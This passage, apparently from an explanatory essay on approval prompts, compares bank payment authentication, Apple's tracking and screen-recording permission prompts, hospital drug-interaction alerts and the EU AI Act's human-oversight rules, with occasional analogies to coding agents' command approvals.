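Authentication is much weaker against criminals who persuade people to pay them. Someone who believes she is talking to her bank will enter the code herself. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% the year before. Customers bore about 85% of all fraud losses on transfers, compared with 38% on cards. The approval step may have left customers who were tricked worse off in one respect, since a bank can point out that they authorised the payment.

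A new EU regulation would require a bank to refund a customer tricked by a fraudster impersonating that bank, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The customer would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that a bank refusing a refund because the customer was grossly negligent would have to prove the negligence. The refund right doesn't cover investment or romance scams. The European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and the main refund rules would apply from late 2028 at the earliest. The regulation keeps authentication and clarifies its exemptions, according to Zammit and Savona.

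### Asking less by rule

Those exemptions already remove a large share of the prompts. Banks mostly skip authentication for small payments, so in 2024 they authenticated only 40% of electronic card payments by number but 64% by value. A customer can tap her card for a coffee without entering a PIN, put a payee on a trusted list so that later payments can skip authentication, or authenticate once for a subscription.

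Under another exemption, software reviews an online payment and estimates its risk from things such as the customer's location and usual behaviour. If the risk is low, the payment provider may skip authentication for amounts up to 500 euros, provided that its overall fraud rate is low enough. This exemption covered 29% of the online and other remote card payments that went through without authentication in 2024.

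A provider that uses an exemption is liable for any unauthorised payment that results, which gives it a reason not to ask customers too little. It also has a reason to ask less, because customers then complete more purchases. A software team that follows a satisfaction metric has only a reason to ask less. If the maker of a coding agent had to pay for the damage from every command its reviewer wrongly allowed, it would have to weigh both reasons too.

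Remote card payments exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments. The EBA and ECB note that exempt remote payments mostly had more fraud than card payments as a whole, and suggest that criminals may target the exemptions. But the overall rate of 0.033% includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The payments exempted as low-risk were riskier than the name implies, but these rates don't show that the exemption is causing a surge in fraud.

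Some providers may also be avoiding prompts they should show. Providers reported 26% of unauthenticated remote card payments as outside the scope of the rule, a share the EBA and ECB consider high enough to investigate.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone and iPad apps to show a prompt asking for permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. Advertisers use this tracking to target ads and measure their effect.

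Flurry, an analytics company, reported that about a quarter of people agreed in 2022, while AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, has reported close to half. The companies cover different apps and count differently, but either figure would mean a large loss of data for advertisers.

Apple bears little of that loss. People usually have to answer the prompt only once per app, and they can keep using the app if they refuse. This makes the prompt more like Chrome's notification requests than like a coding agent's request to run a command. It may even raise satisfaction with the iPhone, since it lets people easily refuse something many of them don't want. A company that followed its users' ratings could therefore have added this prompt, particularly since those ratings wouldn't reflect other companies' revenue.

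Apple may also have gained a commercial advantage. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected that Apple held other companies to stricter rules than itself, which could amount to favouring its own services. According to AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency under the gun by German antitrust investigators*, Apple replied that its own ad-measurement system doesn't track people across apps and so needs no consent.

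Competition authorities in other countries acted first. France fined Apple 150 million euros, according to Taylor Wessing's *Current developments in competition law data protection rules* (2025). Steptoe's *Conflicting rules* reports that Italy fined the company nearly 100 million euros in December 2025 for abusing its dominant position.

The German case took longer. Eight media and advertising associations, including the German advertising industry's association, ZAW, complained in April 2021, according to ZAW's *Anticompetitive Effects of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework* (2026). Apple offered to change the prompt's text and layout, but trade groups rejected this as too little, according to MacTech's *German publishers don't like Apple's revised App Tracking Transparency rule tweaks* (2026).

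The case ended in August 2026 with commitments that bind Apple. PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Apple must remove the warning symbol of a raised hand and the word "tracking".
- App makers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want to show personalised advertising.
- App makers get three ways to avoid asking the same person for consent twice.

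Apple had four months to make the changes, which apply only in Germany. They will stay in force for seven years under an independent monitor, according to iClarified (2026), and could influence what other EU countries demand. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) calls the outcome an important success that still falls short.

Companies that lose money because of the tracking prompt have opposed it for five years but couldn't remove it. Regulators changed how the prompt is presented without abolishing it. The new version will probably persuade more people to agree, since wording and layout had a large effect in the experiments on consent dialogs. That would be an improvement only if the old wording frightened people rather than informed them.

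### Screen-recording reminders on the Mac

Apple's tracking prompt let users refuse with little downside. In 2024, Apple planned another prompt that would mostly interrupt people who had already given permission.

Mac apps need permission to record the screen. During tests of macOS Sequoia, released that autumn, users found that they had to confirm this permission for each app every week and after every restart. Engadget's *macOS Sequoia may require weekly permissions for screen recording apps* noted that this would affect Zoom, Slack and Discord, which can share a user's screen, as well as apps made for recording. heise online's *macOS 15* pointed out that Apple had once mocked Windows Vista for similar prompts.

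The prompt could help someone who has forgotten that an app can see her screen, or who doesn't know that another person installed it. But people nearly always say yes to an app they use every day. One developer complained on Apple's forum, in *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, that he used six trusted apps and wanted an "always allow" option. Under the weekly plan, he would have answered 312 prompts a year, plus up to six after each restart.

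Apple partly backed down within weeks. 9to5Mac reported that, after complaints from prominent Mac writers and others, the sixth test version showed the prompt monthly and no longer showed it after a restart. The developer with six apps would now answer 72 prompts a year, 77% fewer than before. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* (2024) still described the reminders as unnecessary and based on a mistaken idea of how people judge risks.

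This case comes closest to meeting the four conditions for removal. Apple controlled the prompt and heard the complaints, the prompt's benefit would have been hard to see in any rating, and no obvious law required it. Apple sharply reduced the number of prompts in response to the complaints, but it kept the rest and didn't offer the permanent approval the developer wanted. It may have thought a monthly reminder was worth some annoyance, or that the complaints would fade with prompts that infrequent.

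Apple could also have asked users less often without giving up much protection. Chrome withdraws some permissions from websites that people have stopped visiting, so people who still use a site aren't interrupted. A similar rule for screen recording would withdraw access from forgotten apps, but it wouldn't expose a hidden app that records all the time, whereas a reminder might.

### Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

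In many hospitals, doctors prescribe on a computer that warns them if two drugs could interact dangerously. They can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of drug-interaction alerts.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. When experts checked samples of overridden interaction alerts, they judged anywhere from 0% to 95% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. That range is so wide that a hospital can hardly judge its own alerts from the published average.

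Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). If these reasons were accurate, doctors followed the alert's advice in about 60% of overrides, but some may have picked the first answer that closed the dialog.

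Doctors may also value a system whose alerts they mostly override. In a survey reported in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, 88.4% of respondents rated their hospital's system as moderately to very useful. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that doctors recognise the system's value despite its flaws, and that some override an alert but then order a heart test because of it. Finding a system useful isn't the same as enjoying it, and the doctors might have rated one with fewer alerts even higher. But the survey is a good reason not to infer dissatisfaction from a high override rate, or to assume that users never credit a prompt with preventing harm. Doctors know what a bad drug interaction looks like, whereas most of the Windows users in Motiee and colleagues' study didn't know what the UAC prompt protected them from.

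### Fewer alerts or harder ones

Hospitals have tried to improve the alerts by removing the less important ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices connected to two Harvard teaching hospitals that had done this. Doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years, a higher share than in most other studies. The study had no comparison group, so other differences between the practices may explain the higher rate.

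Even after screening, some overrides were unsafe. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Another approach is to make only the serious alerts hard to dismiss. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drugs. One showed every interaction alert in the same way, and its doctors accepted 34% of the most severe alerts. The other sorted alerts into levels by severity, and its doctors accepted all of the most severe ones because they couldn't continue without removing one of the drugs. The next most severe level is more informative, since doctors at both hospitals could override those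 alerts. They accepted 29% with the tiered system and 10% without it. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Making alerts harder to override can also hurt patients. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial of an alert about combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors who saw the nearly unavoidable alert dropped the order about 57% of the time, compared with about 14% in the control group. But the trial ended early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed. When a false alarm stops a coding agent from running a command, it usually just delays some work, which is much less harmful.

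*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors could override an alert only by getting that day's password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. They can hardly have done so by reflex, so they presumably thought the treatment was worth the risk. People can therefore approve most requests even when they pay attention, which is another reason not to treat Claude Code's high approval rate as proof that developers don't read the prompts.

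### Why hospitals keep so many

Doctors lose time to drug-interaction alerts but usually can't turn them off. Hospitals decide which alerts to show, often starting from a software supplier's list, and both hospitals and suppliers have to consider lawsuits. If a supplier leaves out a rare interaction and a patient dies, the family's lawyers can point to the missing warning. Including a thousand trivial interactions takes a few seconds of doctors' time per alert but doesn't lead to lawsuits.

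*Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified to Reduce 'Alert Fatigue' While Still Minimizing the Risk of Litigation* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2011) argues that fear of liability encourages suppliers to warn too much, and that suppliers could cut the less important alerts without taking on much legal risk. If so, the fear is partly mistaken, but doctors still see the extra alerts it causes.

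Liability thus pushes hospitals to keep or add prompts, while satisfaction metrics push them to remove prompts, but liability doesn't reliably produce good ones. Payment providers have more balanced incentives, because they lose sales when they ask customers to confirm a payment but may have to cover any fraud if they skip that step.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also requires human control over systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most coding agents would fall outside this category when developers use them for ordinary software work.

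The EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so approving everything without reading it might not count as effective oversight.

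Article 14 calls for oversight that is proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A company could argue that monitoring and a stop button are enough for a given system. That argument would be weaker for an agent that can do irreversible damage before a person can press the button. A regulator might then expect approval before actions that could cause such damage, although the text doesn't settle this.

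The Act mostly relies on broader oversight, but it requires individual approval in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A single false match could lead to someone's arrest. Lawmakers can make an exception for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider two confirmations disproportionate.

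These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them through a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
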